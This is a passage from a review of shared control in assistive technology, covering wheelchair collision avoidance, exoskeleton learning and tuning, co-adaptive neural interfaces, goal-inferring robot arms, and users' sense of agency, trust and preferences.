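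- **Basic safety** slowed the chair within 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stopped it at 30.
- **Steering correction** turned the chair away from obstacles and kept it moving.
- **Automatic** drove the whole route, though the resident could stop it.

Each resident used all three modes in five situations, including a lift, a hallway and a table. Residents ranked steering correction above basic safety in 28 of 50 rankings and below it in 9, with no preference in the rest. They ranked it above automatic driving 26 times and below it 17 times. They tended to rank automatic driving first in the hallway, but at the table they tended to prefer basic safety to it. Some waved their hands or shouted "stop!" as the automatic chair took them toward the table edge.

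Their complaints show how the failures differ for the driver. *Stopping* prevents the collision but leaves the driver stuck. When the chair stopped for a box in the hallway, one man had to find his way around it by trial and error. The chair announced each stop aloud and vibrated the joystick, but three residents also wanted to know things like where the obstacle was or which way to steer. A stop is especially hard to understand when the obstacle is behind the driver or below their line of sight.

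*Refusing a wanted approach* happens when the same rule stops the chair somewhere the user wants to get close. A chair that always stops 30 centimetres from an obstacle can't park at a table, so the researchers let it creep forward at a "docking" speed when the task was to park. This was possible because the operator knew every destination in advance. A real chair would have to infer the destination, and the study doesn't test how residents would react when it guessed wrong. One man, already frustrated by directions that conflicted with where he wanted to go, asked for a chair that was "less cautious of obstacles".

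*Veering* keeps the chair moving, which probably explains much of the preference for steering correction, but the driver loses some control over direction. Two residents noticed jerks when they and the operator disagreed strongly. Corrections annoyed another resident while he was backing into a parking space, which he felt he could do alone. Veering is also riskier than stopping if the sensors have missed something, because the chair may turn toward it.

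### Who gains

The most experienced driver among the residents said that the help "made no difference" and that he wouldn't use it. The researchers thought he was probably right. A resident with Parkinson's disease wanted the chair to drive itself when his symptoms made movement difficult and wanted control at other times, so a fixed level of help would suit him only some of the time.

Urdiales's method continuously adjusts the level of help by weighting the driver's and the machine's commands according to how efficient each is at that moment. When 30 hospital inpatients with physical and cognitive impairments used such a chair, their driving performance became much more similar, as expected if the weakest drivers were getting the most help.

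The people who gain most may be those who can't drive an ordinary powered wheelchair at all, and so don't appear in collision counts. Five people with cerebral palsy or brain injuries tried the Collaborative Wheelchair Assistant, which gently draws the chair toward a path chosen on a screen. None could drive a powered wheelchair independently before the trial, but all five could operate one with the system.

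## How users and machines adapt to each other

People who use a device for long enough learn to predict it. Someone wearing an ankle exoskeleton, for example, learns when the motor will push in each step and can relax the calf muscles in time to benefit. This learned prediction, called an internal model, covers both the user's body and the machine. A change to the controller makes part of this model wrong, which is probably why one man's accuracy dropped when researchers recalibrated the decoder of his brain-controlled wheelchair. A user who doesn't yet have an internal model can also cause the machine to infer the wrong intention, as the newcomer to the powered leg did by loading it in an unusual way.

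Sometimes the machine stays the same and the user learns to operate it, and sometimes someone adjusts the machine's settings to fit the user. In a co-adaptive system, the user and the machine change at the same time, so each adjusts to something that is also changing.

### Learning a machine that stays the same

Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, measured how long this learning takes. Fifteen healthy young adults who had never worn an exoskeleton walked on a treadmill with motors assisting both ankles. After a day of initial tests, most trained for five days, starting each with 72 minutes of walking. The researchers kept returning to one "generic" pattern of torque and measured metabolic cost, the energy the body uses, from the wearer's breathing. They fitted this curve to the results:

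cost = a + a₀ · e^(−ωt)

Here t is the number of minutes of assisted walking so far, a is the level at which the cost settles, a₀ is the extra cost at the start, and ω sets how fast the extra cost disappears.

The curve came within 5% of its final level after about 109 minutes of assisted walking, spread over more than one day. Before training, the generic pattern saved 10% of the energy needed to walk with the motors applying no torque. In the group that benefited most from training, it eventually saved 31%.

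Many exoskeleton studies test people in a single session. If the energy saving starts at 10% and ends at 31%, a curve with this learning time gives a saving of about 16% after 20 minutes and 23% after an hour. Researchers who stopped at either point would substantially underestimate the device's benefit. They could also choose the wrong design, because a controller that is easy for beginners may outperform one that would help experienced users more. Poggensee and Collins suspect that poor training caused some of the problems attributed to exoskeletons.

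The 109 minutes may not apply to other devices or users. Poggensee and Collins expect that hip devices may be easier to master, and that people with neurological conditions may need more time or more targeted training. Users also learn interfaces designed to feel natural. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* (Krasoulis, Vijayakumar and Nazarpour, 2019) cites evidence that experience makes people better at using software that classifies their muscle signals.

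### Fitting the machine to the user

Human-in-the-loop optimisation searches for good settings while a person uses the device. In their version, Poggensee and Collins described the ankle torque with four numbers: its peak, when the peak came, and how long the torque took to rise and fall. The software tried the generic pattern, its current best estimate, and seven random variations on that estimate for two minutes each. It then ranked the patterns by how much metabolic energy the person used and updated its estimate from the ranking. As the estimate became more certain, the software drew the variations from a narrower range.

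One round took 18 minutes, mainly because breathing responds slowly to a change in effort and the measurements are noisy. Two minutes is too short for breathing to settle, so the software estimated the level it would reach.

For the five people whose optimisation continued from one day to the next, the customised pattern saved 39%, compared with 31% for the generic one. But the customised patterns also had a higher average peak torque (0.68 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight, compared with 0.54), and the best time for that peak varied by less than 2% of a stride between people, so a better generic pattern might have achieved some of the same gain.

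The best settings also change as the user learns. Participants at first found the generic torque too strong but later became comfortable with it. The optimised peak torque was still rising when the experiment ended, and the fitted curve suggests it would have levelled off after about 32 hours of optimisation. Settings chosen on the first day suit a beginner, so they may need changing after a few hours of practice.

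Poggensee and Collins also compared three ways of training, with five people in each group. The table gives results for the generic pattern.

| Training | Time to come within 5% of final cost | Final energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern throughout | 218 minutes | 28% |
| Optimisation continued each day, with variation shrinking | 131 minutes | 31% |
| Optimisation restarted each day, with variation staying high | 81 minutes | 17.5% |

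The third group stopped improving soonest, but with a worse result. Poggensee and Collins suggest that people who kept encountering very different patterns may have settled on a cautious way of walking that worked tolerably with all of them. Some variation seems to help people explore, but too much leaves them without a stable machine to learn. The groups were small, and the first included people who did well from the start, so the ranking is tentative.

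### Letting users choose their own settings

Users can also search for suitable settings themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 healthy people with no exoskeleton experience use a thumbstick to adjust four timings while walking in a hip exoskeleton. These were when in each stride the motors began to push the thigh backward, when that push peaked, when it reversed, and when the forward push peaked. The peak torque stayed at 12 newton-metres.

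Participants took 10.9 minutes on average to find a setting they liked. With it, they used 16.6% less energy than with the motors applying no torque, although most felt less in control. Based on the device's weight, Schäfer and colleagues estimate the saving at 13.1% compared with wearing no exoskeleton. Tuning took about a quarter of the time an earlier study spent optimising two settings from breathing measurements.

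Preferences varied widely, with some timings differing between people by more than a fifth of a stride. But moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride had no significant effect on energy use, so these differences may not mean that people need individual settings. The researchers also didn't measure energy use at the settings where everyone started. The 16.6% therefore shows that the chosen assistance worked, but not how much the tuning contributed.

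#### Why people may not prefer the least effort

Users care about comfort and feeling safe as well as saving energy. The setting that minimizes total energy use can also make some muscles work harder. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* (Poggensee and Collins, 2024) found that large amounts of ankle assistance increased muscle activity at joints the exoskeleton did not power, and recommends studying this effect over long-term use to prevent overuse injuries.

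Users may also be unable to feel which setting saves energy. Small changes in metabolic energy use are hard to notice, but a motor that reverses at the wrong moment is easier to feel because it pushes against the leg. That may be why participants in the tuning experiment agreed most closely on when the backward push should reverse.

A third possibility is that people stop searching early. The participants changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of their adjustments, and some tried values on only one side of the starting point. Everyone started with the backward push reversing at 50% of the stride, and the average choice was 44%. Two studies that minimised measured effort arrived at 39% and 33%. The participants may have preferred 44%, or they may have stopped when the timing felt good enough. The researchers had also asked them to find a preferred setting "that reduces walking effort", so their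 choices weren't independent of effort.

Schäfer and colleagues propose combining the methods, so that the user quickly finds a promising region and a short optimisation then refines it. This seems sensible, especially because people could repeat a quick tuning process once they had more practice.

#### Starting from other people's movements

A machine can adapt faster to a new user if it has learned from many other people. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Adaptation Across Users and Tasks for Exoskeletons via Meta-Learning*, trained a neural network to predict elbow movements from videos and motion-capture recordings of 42 tasks. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to do well on the training tasks, whereas meta-learning looks for starting weights that do well on each task *after* a small adjustment to it.

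A new user first performs the task once with the motor off. The software uses that recording to make five small updates to the network, and the motor then pulls the elbow along the path the network predicts. Five people who were new to the exoskeleton tried it on three tasks. Average activity in a forearm muscle that helps bend the elbow fell in every task, from a 37% drop when lifting a dumbbell to a 54% drop when making an "OK" gesture.

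The experiment did not compare the adapted network with an unadapted one, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from personalisation. The controller also cancelled the estimated weight of any load, which would have helped even with a mediocre prediction. The network learns how someone moves without help, so if they move differently once the motor assists them, the device will need another demonstration or some way to keep learning.

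### When both keep learning

When the user and the machine both adapt, they can both correct the same error and overshoot. Suppose a user controls a cursor with muscle signals, and it moves half as far as intended. The user tenses twice as hard, while the decoder doubles its gain, the amount of movement it produces for a given signal. Either correction alone would have been enough, but together they move the cursor twice as far as intended. If both then halve their contribution, the cursor is back to half the intended distance, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

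A slower decoder avoids this. If the decoder had increased its gain by only 19%, the cursor would have overshot by 19%, and a second round of corrections in the same proportion would have left it only 4% short.

Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, models the two learners as players in a game. Each repeatedly adjusts its own behaviour to reduce a cost:

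cost = (tracking error)² + λ · (own effort)²

The decoder's "effort" is the size of its gains, and λ sets how heavily that effort counts. In one simplified case, with λ at 0.5, each update multiplies a player's distance from a stable solution by 1 − 2r, where r is that player's learning rate. At r = 0.25, the distance halves with each update. Above r = 1, every correction overshoots by more than the last, so both learning rates have to stay below 1. If λ is zero, strong muscle signals with a low gain work as well as weak signals with a high gain, so nothing makes the players settle on one combination.

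Madduri tested decoders that adapted slowly or quickly with 14 people, who used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. Participants tracked the target less well with the fast decoder throughout the five-minute trials, and they improved less. They also seemed to change their own control less, perhaps because the decoder was changing too quickly for them to keep up.

Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the kind of experiment behind that last finding can't separate changes in the user from changes in the situations the user faces. For example, a user might always tense with a strength of 10, however far the cursor is from the target. Dividing strength by error gives a response of 2 per centimetre when the error is 5 centimetres, and 5 per centimetre when the error is 2 centimetres. A decoder that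 reduced the errors would therefore make this user appear to have changed strategy.

Waggoner's objection doesn't affect the result that tracking was worse with the fast decoder. Separate evidence suggests that users learned something, because they tracked better when they repeated the same decoder conditions in the second half of the session. How they changed remains uncertain. To find out, Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder and measuring how users respond.

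The machine's learning rate may not need to match the user's exactly. In the simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, a fairly broad range of learning rates for the machine worked for a given user. According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, but with occasional adjustments users develop skill much as they do with a fixed decoder.

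*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) showed that, under its model's assumptions, co-adaptation can't outperform the best fixed decoder used by someone who has learned it optimally. Co-adaptation may still help in practice, because designers may not know the best decoder in advance, and even a good one can become outdated when electrodes shift.

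Adaptive decoders also need a way to identify errors. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* notes that many methods require the user's intended path. That path is easy to determine when the target is on a screen. In a kitchen, the machine would have to infer the goal, and if it inferred the wrong one, it would adjust its decoder to correct movements the user had meant to make.

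### A robot that leads or yields

Users can adapt their goals as well as their movements. Most of the goal-inference methods described earlier assume that the user has chosen the right goal. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. A user might steer a robot arm toward a bottle that it can't grasp securely, when another bottle would be a better choice. The robot in this study estimates which bottle the user wants and how willing the user is to change plans.

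In the model, a user's adaptability is the probability A that they switch to the robot's choice when it visibly heads for a different bottle. The probability that they keep to their original plan is 1 − A. Suppose the robot starts by treating five values of A, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, as equally likely. It moves right, and the user clearly keeps pushing left. Bayes' rule lowers the average estimate of A from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.17. If the user had switched at the first opportunity, the estimate would have risen to 0.75.

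The robot then weighs the benefit of the better goal against the penalty for disagreeing with the user. In the experiment, reaching the "optimal" bottle was worth 11 points and reaching the other was worth 10, while each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32. Roughly speaking, three steps of disagreement subtract less than the one-point gain, and four subtract more. The robot can therefore gain by leading briefly, but with a stubborn user it soon does better by yielding.

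The penalty is essential because only the robot moves the arm. When two people carry a table, either can hold it still, so neither can finish without the other. A joystick user cannot hold the arm still, so a robot that maximised only task performance would ignore the user.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people, who used a joystick-controlled arm to clear two bottles from a table three times. With mutual adaptation, 12 of 16 people switched to the bottle the robot chose at least once. When the robot followed the user's preference, 2 of 17 changed bottle. The remaining participants used a robot that always went to its own choice and trusted it less than the mutual-adaptation group trusted theirs. Trust did not differ significantly between the mutual-adaptation group and the group whose robot always followed the user. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*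 (2017) describes a similar pattern in table-carrying and social-navigation experiments.

### When leading becomes steering

In the bottle experiment, neither bottle was better. The researchers asked each person which one they wanted, then defined the other as optimal. The improvement in "performance" therefore measured how often people gave up their own choice. They had heard no reason to switch, only that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs.

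The experiment was meant to imitate cases where the robot has useful information, such as that a bottle is too heavy. But a robot that was wrong about which bottle was better would have acted the same way, and people would presumably have given in just as often. Trust ratings might not reveal this problem, since people who gave up their choice still rated the robot highly.

The model also can't distinguish a user who has been persuaded from one who has given up. For a person with weak hands, holding the joystick against the robot may take more effort than the choice of bottle is worth. The robot would record giving in as high adaptability and lead more, so it would override the user's preference most often when the user has the most difficulty objecting.

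Steering can be less visible when the machine changes how a person moves rather than which goal they pursue. In Madduri's cursor experiment, changing the penalty on the decoder's effort changed the user's estimated effort but had no significant effect on tracking. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), Sam Burden, one of the researchers, suggests using such effects in rehabilitation to bring about muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction. A patient who wants to recover that movement might welcome this, but it would be harder to defend in an everyday device if the user didn't know the machine was making them work harder.

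It seems reasonable for a machine to lead when it has relevant information the user lacks, is pursuing something the user wants, and can easily be refused. These conditions could hold when a grasp is insecure, but not when the user is choosing between tea and coffee, because the better drink is the one the user prefers. A designer can give both drinks the same reward in the robot's model, so that the robot earns no extra reward by disagreeing with the user.

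## How a mismatch affects sense of control, trust and preference

When a robot arm heads for the wrong object, or takes an odd route to the right one, its user has to correct it or wait. The surprise can also make the user feel less in control, trust the device less, or stop wanting its help. These effects don't always occur together, and a device can perform well while causing all of them.

The sense of agency is a person's experience of causing and controlling a movement or its effects. Psychologists often explain it with the comparator model, in which the brain predicts what a movement will look and feel like, then compares this prediction with what the senses detect. The person experiences the movement as their own if the two match, but the sense of agency weakens if they differ noticeably.

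Suppose a user pushes a joystick left, expecting the gripper to move left. If it also moves slightly forward, the difference may be too small to notice. If it moves mostly forward, the user is likely to feel that something else is steering. The model also implies that a machine can do much of the work without reducing the user's sense of agency, provided it does what the user expects.

### Agency and the machine's share

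Collier and colleagues measured how agency changes with the arbitration weight α. They had 24 people steer a robot arm to a small can in five pairs of reaches, without telling them how much the machine was helping. After each pair, participants judged which reach had involved more help. They also rated their agreement with four statements about the second reach, including one that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will".

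People could usually tell two settings apart when α differed by 0.2 or more, but most judged settings that differed by 0.1 to be the same. Many users might therefore not notice the help from Fu and colleagues' arm, which limits α to 0.1.

All four agency ratings fell as α rose. Most of the fall came between 0.25 and 0.75, with no significant difference between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. A wrong guess about the goal can't explain the fall, because there was only one can and the software steered straight toward it.

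Reaches with higher agency ratings had longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52). This suggests a trade-off between feeling in control and performing well, but the correlation pools reaches made at five values of α. Raising α straightens the path and lowers agency, so path length and agency would be correlated in the pooled data even if they were unrelated at any one setting. Some reaches at high α had both a nearly straight path and an agency rating above the midpoint of the scale.

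In the second part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial while grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials. This may not reflect a preference for an even split, because the dial always started at 0.5 and participants left it unchanged during the movement in two thirds of trials. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the default may have influenced people and that using a dial while steering may have been too demanding. Starting the dial at random values would help to separate preference from the effect of the default.

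Participants chose an α of about 1 in 20.3% of trials and 0 in only 4.7%. Some evidently accepted a weaker sense of agency for an easier task, at least when grasping a golf ball in a laboratory. More than half of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

### The disagreement angle

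A device can't give its user a questionnaire in the middle of a reach. Collier and colleagues therefore propose a substitute that software can calculate continuously, the angle between the user's command and the command the robot carries out:

θ_d = atan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

Here a_user is the user's velocity command and a_output is the executed one. Their cross product and dot product together give the angle between them, from 0° when they point the same way to 180° when they point in opposite directions.

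The angle depends on α and on how far apart the user's and machine's commands were before blending. This table shows the result when both commands have the same speed:

| α | Commands 60° apart | Commands 10° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 2.5° |
| 0.5 | 30° | 5° |
| 0.75 | 46° | 7.5° |
| 1 | 60° | 10° |

A machine with three quarters of the control can thus cause less disagreement than one with a quarter, if its command is close to the user's. In the experiment, the average angle tended to be larger when participants rated their agency below the midpoint, as the comparator model predicts.

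However, the measure assumes that users expect the arm to follow their push, whatever α is. If a user pushes 40° past a phone to offset the arm's pull toward a cup, the disagreement angle is 40°, even though the arm is doing what the user expects. The angle also doesn't capture differences in speed and timing.

A designer could use the angle to reduce α whenever the disagreement becomes too large. This would protect the user's sense of agency, but it would also withdraw help from a user whose hand had slipped toward an obstacle and who needs a large correction.

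### When help strengthens the sense of agency

An exoskeleton moves the wearer's body, so the wearer can feel a mismatch as well as see it. Schäfer and colleagues asked the 11 people in their hip-exoskeleton study about their sense of agency. The average score was 0.80 out of 1 when the motors applied no torque and 0.49 when they provided assistance that the wearers had tuned themselves. One person scored higher with assistance. The motors' peak torque was only about 17% of the peak torque the hip produces to move the thigh backward in normal walking, so even modest assistance can greatly reduce the sense of agency.

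Schäfer and colleagues suggest that these first-time users hadn't yet learned to predict the exoskeleton. If so, the agency score should recover with practice, but the researchers measured it early in the session and can't show whether it did.

In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (2020), Endo, Fröhner and colleagues had 22 people push a handle toward one of three targets. In some blocks of trials, a motor briefly pushed the handle toward the correct target, and in others toward a wrong one. Average agency was 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with a correct push and 0.56 with an incorrect one.

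People felt more in control when the motor pushed the right way than when it pushed the wrong way, even though they supplied slightly less of the useful force (77% versus 80%). This difference in felt control fell just short of statistical significance. Correct pushes also did not make people feel more in control than having no help.

Computer assistance increased people's sense of agency in some experiments. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had people use two keys to steer a moving dot, which responded late, into a square. People did better and reported more agency when the computer ignored their wrong key presses, even though this meant discarding many of their commands. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had people track a moving target with a joystick. Agency rose with the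 level of automation and began to decline only above 90%.

These results are hard to explain if agency depends only on whether each movement matches each command. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, offer a plausible explanation. When a system responds late or unpredictably, people can't easily compare their actions with the results moment by moment, so they judge their control more by whether they succeed. When they already have good control, success adds little to their sense of control, and they are more likely to notice the machine's interference.

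That would explain why agency fell in the studies by Collier and by Schäfer, where people used a responsive joystick or their own healthy legs. It also suggests that someone who struggles to steer a robotic arm with a head switch might gain agency from the same help, but neither study tested such users.

The amount of help that people accept also varies between tasks, so there is no single value of α below which people always keep their sense of agency. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a 2014 review, describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people click on targets with a mouse. The researchers measured agency indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between one's action and its effect as shorter than it is. Binding persisted with mild assistance but weakened significantly with medium and high assistance.

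#### The timing of help

Davis and colleagues tested whether a machine can preserve agency by acting when the user would have acted anyway. Twenty people without limb differences wore a shoulder harness that controlled a virtual gripper, as in a prosthesis driven by a cable from the opposite shoulder. When an object began to slip, they had to tighten the gripper to stop it. The machine also tightened the gripper, starting 0 to 600 milliseconds after the slip began. Participants could feel the change in force through the harness.

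Participants felt more in control when the timing of the machine's help was closer to their own reaction time, usually 200 to 300 milliseconds. This effect held even when they knew they were being helped, and they still stopped the object sooner than without help. Users expect to feel a grip tighten as they tighten it, rather than immediately.

This creates a conflict for an automatic slip reflex like the one Matos and colleagues built, which is useful because it acts before the user can. The virtual object in their study fell at up to half a metre per second, so each extra 100 milliseconds of delay could let it slip another 5 centimetres. It was infinitely long and could never leave the gripper, but a real glass could hit the floor before the reflex began if the reflex were timed to preserve the user's sense of control. Most users would presumably accept feeling less responsible for the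 save if the glass was less likely to fall.

### Losing trust in a device that still works

Trust concerns what the user expects the device to do next. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (Chang, Torres and Stuart, 2025) studied how trust changes when users can repair the machine's mistakes. Nine people wore a forearm gripper that either a motor or the wearer's wrist could close. They moved foam blocks between platforms and said "open" or "close" to operate the motor. They believed the device recognized their voice, but a researcher was secretly controlling it.

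The gripper worked normally for the first 27 grasps. In 12 of the next 27, it stopped after closing only 20% to 60% of the necessary distance. It then worked normally for another 27. Participants recovered from most of the errors by bending the wrist back to finish the grasp, and on average dropped no more than one block in each round of nine.

Trust fell significantly during the errors, but the number of drops, completion time and reported workload did not change significantly. Trust returned to its earlier level once the errors stopped. Counting only successful grasps would not have revealed the loss of trust.

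The errors may have slowed participants even though completion time stayed stable. Participants were faster at the end of the experiment than at the start, so improvement with practice may have hidden some of the delay. Their first reaction after the motor stopped also remained more forceful than before the errors, although their trust ratings had recovered. This may reflect lasting caution or a learned habit.

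The experiment shows that people can forgive a short run of harmless errors. The researchers had warned participants about malfunctions and demonstrated how to fix them, and a dropped foam block did no damage. Errors the wearer can't undo, such as a hand opening too early, might reduce trust for longer.

### Detecting surprise in the brain

If a device could detect that it had surprised its wearer, it could stop or correct itself without waiting for a command. When a person notices an error, their brain produces a characteristic electrical signal, called an error-related potential, that electrodes on the scalp can record.

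Tacca, Nassour and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit*, studied five healthy people wearing a soft sleeve that bends the elbow when it inflates. The wearers moved a cursor along a path on a screen by moving their arm. In some blocks, the researchers deliberately made the sleeve err at 30% of the steps, either by inflating when it shouldn't or by releasing its support.

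The brain response peaked about 340 milliseconds after the computer triggered an error, or about 140 milliseconds after the sleeve began to move. When the sleeve worked properly, the response was almost the same as without assistance. That fits the comparator model, since help that matches the wearer's intention should cause no surprise.

Tacca and colleagues then trained software to distinguish errors from normal steps, separately for each kind of signal:

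| Signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brain activity | 76.6% |
| Muscle activity | 68.7% |
| Elbow speed | 77.5% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. Errors occurred in 30% of the steps, so software that always output "no error" would be right about 70% of the time. The elbow's speed was as informative as the brain signals and much easier to measure, but it may show only that the sleeve jerked the arm, not whether the wearer minded.

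False alarms would be a serious problem in daily use, where errors should be much rarer. Suppose one action in 100 is an error, and the software classifies both errors and normal actions correctly 77% of the time. It would raise about 30 false alarms for every error it caught. A device that stopped at each alarm would be nearly unusable, but one that adjusted its settings slowly, based on many signals, might still benefit.

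The cause of the brain response is also uncertain. An error moved the cursor as well as the arm, so people may have been reacting to what they saw rather than what they felt. Some participants reduced the disturbance by stiffening their arms, but this made them work against the device meant to help them. Even a perfect detector would show only that the wearer was surprised, so the device would still have to infer what they wanted instead.

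### What disabled users prefer

Most of the evidence on agency comes from people who don't need the devices. Studies with disabled users have more often measured satisfaction and preference, which depend on effort, reliability and independence as well as agency.

In one study, ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm to fetch objects from shelves in weekly sessions over three weeks. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm grasped it automatically. The other group controlled each movement and rotation of the gripper.

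Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, report that by the end the automatic and manual groups took similar amounts of time, but the automatic mode required significantly less effort. An earlier paper on the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives average satisfaction scores of 2.00 for the automatic group and 2.19 for the manual group, on a scale from −3 to 3. Because the difference and the groups were small, and no participant used both modes, this doesn't show that people prefer manual control, only that saving them effort didn't make them clearly more satisfied.

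Within the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (r = −0.90), while the relationship was weak in the manual group (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate their own poor performance better than the machine's. The manual group also had a skill to improve and became faster with practice.

#### Choosing how to be fed

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a feeding robot with ten people with mobility impairments and showed videos of it to eight more. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the fork picked up the food, how it approached the mouth, and when it approached. Other versions automated one of these three choices, sometimes with deliberate errors.

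The participants had no significant preference between the versions. Automating one choice also didn't make the task feel easier, perhaps because it still left two choices to make. The robot did all the steering in every version, so the results don't show that people would be happy to steer it themselves. One participant, who owned a robot arm without automatic functions, said eating one piece of fruit with it took about 45 minutes. The trials with the feeding robot averaged a minute and a half.

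Some people wanted to delegate certain decisions and keep others. One participant with a high spinal injury wanted to give a single command and set the robot's speed, but let the robot decide everything else. Another liked automatic operation but wanted the robot to ask what to do if it failed to pick up the food. A single setting for "more" or "less" autonomy can't accommodate either preference.

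Users can also adjust the sharing rule themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, customized a robot arm's assistance, and all of them settled on a setting. According to Collier and colleagues, the settings people chose did not give the best performance, even after they had experienced one that did.

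Users may also keep a sense of control by programming a robot in advance. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people rated household robots with different levels of autonomy. A robot programmed by its user largely preserved the sense of agency, even though it then acted on its own. For riskier tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, people more strongly preferred robots that gave them control.

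### Impairment, reliability and fatigue

In the feeding study, the six people with greater impairments gave significantly higher ratings on questions about control and effort than the four with lesser impairments. They also found the robot more useful. This fits the idea that people who can do less without a device will accept more from it. However, they gave higher ratings across all versions, so the result doesn't show that they wanted more autonomy.

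Reliability matters too, although people tolerate some errors more than others. Participants said they would accept, on average, errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. Their real tolerance may be lower, because the robot always recovered after one failed attempt and they were imagining future meals. The researchers also counted a deliberate five-second delay before the robot approached as an error, but none of the participants noticed it.

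Users seem to hold prosthetic hands to stricter standards. *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback* (Jabban, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 37 adults and interviews with 15. Interviewees often valued reliability more than extra functions, and described trust as being able to count on the hand to do what they expected. One said he didn't wear his prosthesis all the time partly because it failed perhaps 5% of the time, so he always had to second-guess it.

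Chang and colleagues cite estimates that people make 4,000 to 7,000 grasps a day. If a prosthesis made a tenth of those, a 5% failure rate would mean 20 to 35 failures a day. Many would be harmless, but the user can't predict which ones will happen with a hot drink in hand. Survey respondents worried about holding babies and shaking hands.

Preferences that depend on reliability can change as devices improve. The man with underdeveloped hands in Zaman and colleagues' study expected his own preferences to change for this reason. A survey about today's devices may therefore not predict what people will want from better ones.

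There is less evidence about fatigue. The wheelchair driver with Parkinson's disease shows that one person's preference can change with their symptoms, and Schäfer and colleagues note that preferences may depend on a user's physical and mental state. But none of these studies compared what the same people wanted when rested and when tired, even though tired users may gain most from help and have less strength to resist it when it is wrong.

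## Showing the machine's inference and letting the user overrule it

Suppose a box of tissues and a cup are close together on a table, and the user of a robot arm wants a tissue. If the software infers this correctly but the arm's path could lead to either object, the user keeps steering because they can't tell whether it is safe to let go. If the software chooses the cup instead, the user may not notice until the arm is close to the objects and needs a large correction. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose solving both problems by changing how the arm moves.

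### Moving so that the goal is obvious

Motion is legible if an onlooker can quickly tell where it is going. The most legible path is often longer than the most direct one, because it bends away from other objects the machine might be heading for. At each moment, Liu and colleagues' software chooses the movement a that maximises

λ · L(a) + Q(a), where L(a) = log P(a | g*) − log max P(a | g)

Here g* is the goal the software considers most likely, and the maximum is over all the other goals. P(a | g) is the probability that a noisily rational user heading for g would choose movement a, so L is high when the movement would make sense for g* but not for any other goal. Q is higher the closer the movement brings the gripper to g*, and λ sets how much legibility counts. When λ is 0, the arm takes the direct route.

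Suppose the tissues and cup are far away and 10° apart as seen from the gripper. Moving 10 centimetres straight toward the tissues also brings the gripper 9.85 centimetres closer to the cup, so the user learns very little about which object the arm is heading for. Moving the same distance at 30° to the tissues, on the side away from the cup, brings the gripper 8.7 centimetres closer to the tissues and 7.7 closer to the cup. The arm makes 13% less progress toward the tissues, but the gap between its progress toward the two objects is more than six times as large.

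The arm's share of the command, α, starts at 0.4. It rises to a maximum of 0.8 as the gripper nears the goal, provided the goal's probability is above 0.6. If the user lets go of the joystick, the arm takes over completely.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two targets that were only about 2° apart as seen from the starting point. They made five runs at each of three settings, in random order. Each run paused halfway, and the participants said whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. They then rated each setting after one more run.

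| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Identified the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Collaboration, out of 10 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With direct motion, people did little better than guessing between the two targets. Both legible settings also reduced steering, but some participants found the stronger one too assertive.

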